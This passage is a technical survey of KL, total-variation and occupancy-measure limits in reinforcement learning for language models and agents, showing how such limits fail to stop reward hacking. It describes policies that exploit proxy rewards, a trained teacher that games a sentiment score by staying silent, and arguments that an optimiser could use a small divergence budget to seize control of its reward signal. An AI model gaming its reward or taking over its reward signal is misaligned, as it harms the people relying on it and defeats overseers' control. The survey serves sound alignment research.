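In their experiments, an eight-billion-parameter model trained stably on mathematics with a threshold of either 0.05 nats on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. Clipping made training less stable. When the thresholds were doubled, training was stable only with both applied together. A cap of 0.05 is 500 times the cap in the 4,096-token example, so none of the bounds explains why these runs succeeded.

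### Choosing a better measure of deviation

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping also measures the wrong thing, because it uses only the probability ratio of the token the model produced. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the usual range, but moves only about 0.01 of the probability mass. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, but gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within a typical lower limit of 0.8.

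Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces the ratio with an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence at each token. The simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability. If a token is already past the threshold, DPPO ignores any update that would push it further.

Researchers tested what makes training unstable with a small model and 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed. Blocking updates on low-scoring responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse, even though these made up no more than 0.5% of updates. Blocking only falls of 0.8 or more was not enough. A few large deviations can evidently cause most of the instability, and an average over all tokens would hide them.

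Like clipping, DPPO ignores an update once a token has moved too far, which does not bring the policy back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cutoff with a smooth penalty that reverses the update instead.

The bounds still depend on length even with a better measure. Qi and colleagues derive the same T(T − 1) bound for language models, and a linear bound of four times the expected sum of the per-token total variations. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that this is a sum over the response, not an average per token. With a total variation of 0.005 per token, the linear bound is about 82 for 4,096 tokens. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a wide family of divergences for tasks that discount later rewards. Its bound still contains the square of the effective horizon,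 which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

DPPO uses the same threshold at every position, but the surrogate's error depends on where deviations occur. A deviation at token t changes the context for the remaining T − t tokens, so an early deviation can combine with many more later ones. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) account for this with CPPO, a method that adds two rules to DPPO.

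One rule multiplies each token's total variation by a position weight, which falls steadily from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end. With a threshold of 0.15 on the weighted value, the first token may deviate by up to 0.15 and the last by up to about 0.19. The theory suggests a steeper decline in the weight, since the coefficient in the bound falls to zero.

The other rule, a cumulative prefix budget, tightens the threshold when earlier tokens have deviated too much on average. Ignoring the position weights, if the allowed average is 0.015 and the first 100 tokens averaged 0.016, their total deviation is 1.6 instead of the allowed 1.5, and the limit for the next token drops from 0.15 to 0.05. A limit on the whole-response average would be looser, because small later deviations could offset large early ones.

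If δ is the per-token threshold and δ_b the allowed average, the budget replaces δ² in the quadratic bound with δ × δ_b. With the settings above and the position weights included, the bound becomes eight times smaller. It still grows as T², and for 8,000-token responses with a reward of at most 1, it is about 360,000. The theorem also assumes that every response stays within the limits, while CPPO, like DPPO, only ignores updates that would break them.

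Measured results are better than the bound suggests. Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives each method's best average score, in percent, within the same training window. GRPO is a common form of clipping.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
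| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust region masking (largest token) | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust region masking (average) | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same divergence estimate and basic threshold. CPPO scored 1.9 to 5.6 points higher. Mao and colleagues link the largest gain to response length, since only the 30B model wrote responses of up to 16,000 tokens, but that model also differed in size and architecture. Their ablations on the smaller models are stronger evidence. Each rule alone improved on DPPO, and shuffling the position weights made the results worse, so the order of the weights seems to matter.

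These gains are in mathematics scores, and the same design would be a weak safety limit. The prefix budget caps the average deviation, so the total allowance grows with every token. By 8,000 tokens it permits a summed total variation of more than 100, but the sum limits harm only if it stays below 1. For the base models, the budget also loosens as the response deviates more, up to double its minimum. Relaxing the limit late in a run is also hard to justify when the aim is to prevent harm. An agent's last action might be the one that deletes a database, and a deviation there can add as much to the probability of harm as one at the start.

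### Drift over successive updates

All of these methods measure deviation from the policy that generated the latest data. Qi and colleagues found that this is the right choice for stability, because training collapsed when they measured from a recomputed version of that policy's probabilities instead. But the reference point then moves with every update, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes for PPO, the algorithm that made clipping standard.

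Enforcing the cap more strictly doesn't stop the drift. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) replace clipping with an exact calculation. For each token, they find the distribution closest to the updated one that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the previous policy's. They state that this does not keep the model near a fixed reference.

The pump's five-step drift from 0.1 to 0.76 took fairly large updates, but much smaller ones can go just as far. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1%, and each update raises it as far as a KL cap of 0.0001 nats per update allows. After 100 updates its probability is about 52%, and after 200 it is above 99%. The divergences of the first 100 updates sum to 0.01 nats, but by then the policy has diverged from the original by 1.7 nats at this token. When small updates all push in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting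 point grows roughly with the square of their number. If one token in a hundred diverged by 1.7 nats, a 4,096-token response would diverge from the original policy by about 70 nats.

Even if every policy update were guaranteed not to lower the expected reward, a harm that the reward leaves out could become more common while the expected reward kept rising.

A KL penalty limits drift from the original policy only if its reference stays fixed. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty came to dominate the training objective as the model changed, and the updates shrank. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, which loosened the penalty just as it began to restrict drift. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far as the reference, after a trial using the base model instead led to rapid deterioration. Each replacement resets the measured divergence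 to near zero, so late in training it can be low however far the policy has moved from the original.

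## Similar actions, different states: what a policy visits over time

Even when the reference policy stays fixed, limiting how far each action can deviate from it does not control which states the new policy reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a policy that sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The training reward prioritized keeping the cost of insulin low, while the true goal was the patient's health. The new policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference, so the two looked almost the same in any one state. But the small shortfall persisted throughout the day, and typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

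The occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward per step, discounted in the same way, is the sum over all state-action pairs of μ_π(s, a) times the reward for that pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward under any such reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

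### A bound based on states

In the setting that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the developer can't observe the true reward and trains on a proxy. The proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but the two may disagree completely elsewhere. Their theorem limits the damage using the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the new policy's average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1:

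(change in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (change in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The changes are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward over the reference's states and actions.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average of any function of state and action differs between the two policies by at most √χ² times the function's standard deviation under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this to the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, which has variance 1 − r² when both rewards are scaled to variance 1.

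Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 1. The proxy reward must rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees that the true reward has not fallen. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 0.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) later derived the exact worst case, which in this example is a fall of 0.39. Both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, so the tighter one doesn't certify any more policies as safe.

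The same inequality limits time spent in the unsafe set without any proxy. If the reference spends a share p_ref of its time there, the new policy's share is at most

p_ref + √(p_ref (1 − p_ref) χ²)

With p_ref at 0.001 and χ² at 0.1, the limit is 0.011.

However, a share of time can greatly understate the probability of harm. With γ at 0.99, a policy that enters the unsafe set for a single step in every run, at step 100, has an unsafe share of only 0.4%. If one visit is enough to cause harm, the developer should count the run as unsafe from that step onwards, which raises the share to 37%. The state must also include whatever makes it harmful. For the warehouse robot that collides after 1,000 steps without a position check, the state must include the time since the last check.

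### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

In an appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee exists for the usual penalty on action distributions. The result covers every f-divergence, including KL and χ², and any fixed rule for converting the divergence into a penalty. For any such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

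The example has four states. Two of them make the proxy and the true reward agree often enough to be correlated, and the policy can't affect how much time it spends in them. The other two are a good state and a bad state. A run that begins in the good state stays there until the policy takes an action that leads permanently to the bad one. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and the proxy reverses these values.

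The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability. When γ is close to 1, both probabilities are tiny, so the policies are almost identical in every state. But the new policy stays in the good state only half as long on average. The following figures are for a correlation of 0.5:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
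| Chance of leaving per step, reference and new | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.0001 and 0.0002 |
| KL divergence in the good state (nats) | 0.0039 | 0.000039 |
| Discounted average KL per step (nats) | 0.00033 | 0.0000032 |
| Undiscounted sum of KL over the run (nats) | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Change in true reward | −0.083 | −0.083 |

The harmful policy raises the proxy reward by 0.083 in both columns. If the developer subtracts 1,000 times the average KL, the penalty is 0.33 in the first column, so the reference policy scores better. In the second column the penalty is only 0.003, so the harmful policy scores better. With a larger multiplier, the same failure occurs at a value of γ even closer to 1. A cap on the largest divergence in any state fails in the same way. The occupancy penalty from the theorem is about 0.14 in both columns, which exceeds the proxy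 gain, so the harmful policy scores worse than the reference policy.

This is consistent with the KL chain rule, which concerns the undiscounted sum. As γ approaches 1, the sum hardly changes but is spread over a longer run, so the average shrinks towards zero. By Pinsker's inequality, a sum of 0.049 nats means no event's probability can change by more than 0.16. The impossibility result therefore applies to penalties on the average, and a divergence budget for the whole run still works.

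A small sum of action divergences also guarantees similar occupancy measures. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of the per-step divergences, without the factor 1 − γ. The reverse does not hold, since a pump could use up much of a divergence budget by splitting its doses differently while keeping the patient in nearly the same glucose states. An occupancy limit allows such changes.

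### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in five environments, each with a proxy that reinforcement learning could exploit:

- In the glucose simulator, the reference was a network that imitated a standard feedback controller.
- In a traffic simulator, the policy controlled a few cars where a ramp joins a highway. The proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes.
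- In a pandemic simulator, the policy set lockdown levels, and the proxy left out their political cost.
- In a small gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered.
- In a chatbot task, a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on the scores of a small reward model, and a much larger one supplied the "true" reward.

They ran each method with five random seeds and many penalty weights. The table gives the median true reward at each method's best weight. Glucose and traffic rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

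| Method | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | same as action KL |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | same as action χ² |
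| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 | not run |

For glucose, the best action limits prevented the disaster, but none of the 21 combinations of action divergence and weight improved on the reference. Weaker penalties allowed much of the harm to return, with a reward of −460 at a KL weight of 0.0015. Limits on the χ² divergence between state-action occupancies beat the reference at three of seven weights and came close to the result of training on the true reward.

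In principle, a heavy enough penalty should reproduce the reference policy, but the heaviest action KL penalty gave −89 and the heaviest state-action χ² occupancy penalty gave −113. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the gap between methods.

In traffic, action limits worked well. Every KL weight from 0.00025 to 0.01 beat the reference, and the best result was only slightly worse than those of the occupancy limits. A likely reason is that the traffic exploit requires an unusual action, whereas the harmful glucose policy never needs an action that looks unusual on its own. The traffic policy raises the average speed by stopping a car on the ramp indefinitely, which keeps the highway clear but traps the cars behind it. The reference policy, which imitates human drivers, would almost never do that, so even a limit on actions penalizes it heavily.

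All these results benefit from using the true reward to choose the penalty weight, which a developer could not normally measure. An occupancy limit can also rule out good policies. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but their lower bound never rises above zero. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, observe that defences which keep a policy close to a trusted reference often reduce performance somewhat.

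### KL and χ² as penalties

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancies, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 0.001%. That state adds about 0.07 nats to KL but about 10 to χ².

This makes χ² much better at keeping rare harms rare. A χ² limit of 1.7 guarantees a KL divergence below 1 nat and also keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 0.14%, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat alone allows 9.5%. The advantage remains when the developer wants a large improvement. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 90% requires a χ² divergence of at least 80. That limit keeps a one-in-a-million harm below 0.9%, while the KL limit needed for the same improvement allows 32%. KL is also a weak defence when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that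 the proxy occasionally overestimates the reward enormously.

The experiments support χ² less decisively than this arithmetic might suggest. In the chatbot task, χ² beat the reference at five of nine weights, and KL did so at two. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the trained chatbots' answers with the reference model's. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, but KL's worst seed won only 12% of comparisons. In the pandemic simulator, a KL limit on the occupancy of states alone gave the best result, −10.24, compared with −10.68 for χ².

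### From single responses to agents

For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one response, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. If the whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, and the policy does not influence which prompts arrive. The divergence between occupancy measures then equals the divergence between response distributions, averaged over prompts, for both KL and χ².

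Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the equality also holds for KL when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. But the developer must add up the per-token divergences without the factor 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, keeping that factor would make the penalty a hundred times too small. Dividing the penalty by response length, as some developers do, breaks the equality in a similar way.

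Tools and multiple turns change this, as Laidlaw and colleagues predicted. An agent acts on files, databases and web pages, and different sequences of commands can leave them in the same state. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a training setup that judges an agent's success by testing the environment's state, so agents with very different transcripts could do equally well. Agents could also differ by only one rare command, but if that command deletes a database, every later step takes place in a state the reference policy hardly ever visits.

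*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines occupancy over the complete history at the start of each turn, including tool outputs. The chain rule still applies, so per-token divergences add up within each turn and across turns. The paper's guarantee of a higher reward after an update weakens with the square of the number of turns, much as the earlier guarantees did with the number of tokens.

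If each state is a complete history, occupancy reflects every difference between transcripts, including harmless ones. Defining the state as the condition of the files and databases would ignore harmless differences, provided the developer includes everything that matters. If the state leaves out the backups, deleting them doesn't change the measured occupancy.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaced the per-step limit for agents with a limit on state-action occupancy. The reasoning was that a per-step limit gives the model little guidance in states missing from the expert's data, while an occupancy limit steers it towards what the expert did.

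### When the estimate of occupancy fails

A developer can read a language model's token probabilities directly, but must estimate occupancy from sampled runs. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. ORPO uses the discriminator's output to lower the reward for unfamiliar states and actions. In a check on the glucose task, this output was close to the exact value.

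Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator had barely learned in the traffic task. Its loss stayed near 1.4, the value expected from random guessing. The trained policy spent about one step in 2,600 on state-action pairs that the reference never visits, where χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Training the discriminator for longer brought the loss below 0.2 and halved the time spent on such pairs, although the policy's average true reward also fell. In the glucose and pandemic tasks the discriminator flagged no unvisited pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

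The adjustments that keep ORPO stable also weaken it where safety matters most. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the discriminator's effect on the reward because training crashed without a cap. Once the cap is reached, a state that is a million times as common as under the reference is penalized no more than one that is a thousand times as common. They also discard the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². In the earlier example, the state where the new policy spends 1% of its time added about 10 to χ², and this trimming could remove that entire contribution.

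Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated ratio. The sampling term in this bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. The proof also assumes a known upper limit on the ratio, which rules out states that the reference policy never visits.

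## How an optimiser spends a limited divergence budget

A divergence limit restricts the total size of a policy's deviations, but not which deviations it makes. Random deviations mostly cancel out, but an optimiser searches for those that raise the reward most. These are often a few choices that redirect the rest of the run.

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 tokens with a total divergence budget of 10 nats, an average of 0.001 per token. Rounding errors could use up that budget by changing each token's probability at random by about 4.5%. An opening word that the reference chooses once in 22,000 responses would still be about that rare. An optimiser could spend the same 10 nats on making that word certain, then follow the reference exactly. If the word commits the response to a harmful plan, the model carries out the plan over the remaining 9,999 tokens without further divergence, because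 the reference would continue the same way after that word.

### Where the divergence goes

The KL-penalised objective favours this pattern. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum given earlier for complete responses. For text, this also determines what happens at each token. Let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations of a text s. The optimal policy is then

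π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · Z(s followed by a) / Z(s)

The ratio is 1 wherever all possible next tokens lead to equally good prospects, so the policy diverges from the reference only where the choice of token changes the prospects.

Trained models show a similar pattern. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. One version, trained without a KL penalty, still had almost no divergence from the original model at more than 83% of token positions. The other had almost none at more than 98%. Divergence was highest near the start of a response. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's responses recovered the gains from training, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction removed them. Supervised fine-tuning, which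 imitates given answers instead of maximising a reward, changed far more positions.

A cap in every state would rule out a single deviation of 10 nats, but an optimiser can spread the divergence over many steps if the same opportunity keeps coming up. Suppose that at each of 10,000 steps the reference has a 1-in-100-million chance of starting the harmful plan, so that about 1 run in 10,000 includes it. With a cap of 0.001 nats, a new policy can raise the chance to about 0.00012 per step, and 70% of its runs will then include the plan. Its total divergence averages about 5.8 nats per run, almost exactly the minimum that the two-outcome inequality allows for a change this large.

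### Close to the imitator, far from the person

These examples assume the reference policy can be trusted. In practice, a language model's reference is usually an imitator, a network trained to predict what people write. In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes a KL limit much less reliable.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. A policy's divergence from the person can be infinite even when the policy is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the person.

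Suppose a bank clerk never sends money to an unverified account, but an imitator trained on the clerk's records does so with probability 0.005. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the clerk.

The usual training method makes this kind of error likely. It minimises the divergence with the demonstrator (the person being imitated) placed first, which barely penalises an imitator for adding things the demonstrator never does. An optimiser can then exploit these additions. The imitator already gives the forbidden transfer a 1-in-200 chance, so making it certain takes 5.3 nats of divergence. The earlier bound on harm still holds for this policy, but h_ref is now the imitator's probability of harm rather than the clerk's, which was zero.

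### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one idealised imitator, more training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts.

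The theorem concerns events that have never happened before in the imitator's history, such as the first message dated 2030. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction to behave as before until the event happens, and to maximise the reward from then on.
2. The addition makes the program longer and so reduces its starting weight. If it takes 30 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a billion.
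3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. When the event happens, the programs with the added instruction therefore hold at least a billionth of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least a billionth of the probability that the reward maximiser gives it.

The reward maximiser's total divergence from the imitator is then at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, whether 100 steps remain or a billion, and regardless of how the demonstrator would have behaved. The reward maximiser doesn't need to cause an unprecedented event. It can copy the imitator, using none of the budget, until one happens, and then spend the whole budget.

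The addition has to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, and include some fixed code for the search. A reward function that adds up a reward signal is short. More data rules out events that have already happened, so the remaining ones take slightly longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, a step counter reaching a very large round number is always a simple event.

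The theorem gives an upper limit on the divergence needed for the switch, so a tight enough budget can still prevent it. If the imitator gives the reward maximiser's behaviour a one-in-a-billion chance, a lifetime budget of 1 nat keeps the optimised policy's probability of adopting that behaviour below about 6%. The description of the target reward can also get longer as the history grows, though slowly. A larger uncertainty is whether real networks resemble the idealised imitator, which no computer can run. The result also matters for safety only if policies with nearly the maximum reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a very capable agent, because the surest way to keep its reward high may be to take control of the reward signal.

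### Total variation with a perfect reference

Replacing KL with total variation makes the optimiser's choice worse, even when the reference is the trusted demonstrator rather than an imitation. Cohen and colleagues consider a policy that maximises expected reward within a limit on total variation from the reference over whole runs. They prove that this policy takes an action more often than the reference does only if that action maximises the reward.

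Moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the budget wherever it goes, so the optimiser moves it all to the highest-scoring behaviour. With a limit of 0.01, a policy might copy the demonstrator in 99% of runs and seize control of its reward signal in the other 1%, which the demonstrator would never do. Any finite KL budget measured from the demonstrator would rule out this policy.

The total variation limit still keeps the probability of harm from rising by more than one percentage point. Random deviations would raise it by much less than that, but an optimiser with a flawed reward may raise it by the full point.

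### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model released in late 2023 and since surpassed. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation. The policy being trained played the teacher by adjusting Mixtral's token probabilities, and the unadjusted Mixtral was the reference policy. A small sentiment model, DistilBERT, scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

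They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built a hard budget into the policy, with a total of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. At each token, the network set what fraction of its remaining budget to use, so it could spend heavily at the start and very little later.

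An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student did the same. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, so the transcript fitted more replies and earned more reward. Much of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the teacher to remove the blank lines, and the student's replies were not always empty, but the teacher still used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy.

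GPT-3.5-turbo, also now outdated, compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained Mixtral the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% of those with the 10-nat policy. It rated the 10-nat policy above the 20-nat one 82.3% of the time.

If a policy always follows some pattern and its divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the reference must produce that pattern at least about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was much further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them.

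They then trained the policies further on 512-token transcripts with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The switch to silence required only one large divergence, and in a longer conversation more of the transcript came after it.

The experiment was small, with three policies at each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat policy that had learned poorly. Silence is also a much milder failure than the theorem allows for. It required little divergence because it is a simple pattern, not because it maximised the reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple enough to require little divergence. The experiment directly supports the claim that an optimiser can use a small budget to push an imitator into a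 pattern that the imitator then continues by itself.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

An optimiser can also gain by using very little divergence to make extremely rare runs more likely, if those runs have extremely high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. Its result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

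If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The table shows how much divergence it takes to add at least 10 points this way, for one reward whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and another whose chance is e^(−t).

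| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The required divergence approaches zero with the heavy tail, but never falls much below 10 nats with the light tail because higher scores become rare so quickly. The same construction works for a language model if the outcome is a whole response.

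Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that the proxy reward grows without limit while the true utility is no better than the reference's. They prove this for light-tailed utility. The policy is almost indistinguishable from the reference, so the absolute probability of any harm can rise only slightly. But if true utility is also heavy-tailed, a tiny change in the probability of the worst runs could lower its average enormously.

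The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence grow, in which case true utility might also rise. They worry more about a cap on total divergence, because the optimiser must then divide a fixed budget between rare exploits and better ordinary responses. Once the exploits score highly enough, shifting divergence to them from ordinary responses raises expected reward, so Kwa and colleagues expect utility to end up near that of the reference policy.

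A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post presenting the result, pointed out that the policy would normally have to sample some of these rare runs during training to discover them, and that their enormous scores should be easy to spot. One of the researchers replied by softening a claim that detecting the problem would be impossible. The concern remains for a future agent that could work out the exploit without trying it first.

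### Light tails and bounded rewards

Optimisation works much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, errors occur only for responses of middling quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling responses, so selecting for higher scores never raises average quality above the middling range. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why researchers see overoptimisation, in which true quality falls as the proxy reward rises, even with light-tailed reward models.

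"Catastrophic Goodhart" examines two reward models that were small by 2024 standards, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify.

Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. That is a very poor use of divergence, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The measurements were also of total reward, and light-tailed rewards suggest but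 don't guarantee light-tailed errors.

Rewards based on outcomes in the world might be different. The forum post cites financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, and physics simulators, where exploits can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It suggests either bounding the reward or capping how much more likely any action can become, as a quantilizer does. When the real stakes are heavy-tailed, though, bounding the reward hides how bad the worst outcomes are, so a trading agent with a clipped profit signal has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one. Bounding also leaves ordinary reward hacking possible, since, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out, rare responses with extreme proxy scores can dominate even when every reward lies between 0 and 1.

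Another remedy is to change the divergence. For the heavy-tailed reward in the table, the χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as the threshold increases, while KL falls towards zero. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, a family that includes a logarithm of χ² and, as a limiting case, KL. They prove that a limit on the stricter members keeps the expected reward finite for a class of moderately heavy tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that used particular tokens to raise the score, these limits also kept the proxy closer to the intended reward than a KL limit did. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting KL on occupancy instead of actions would not help, because the weakness is in KL itself.

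### An imitator that asks for help

Measuring KL from the trusted person directly would avoid the problem with imitators, but nobody knows the person's exact probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gets round this with an imitator designed to underestimate those probabilities.

The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the probability of a forbidden transfer at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator puts it at 0. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

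As long as the set includes the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that any KL budget measured from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

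Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

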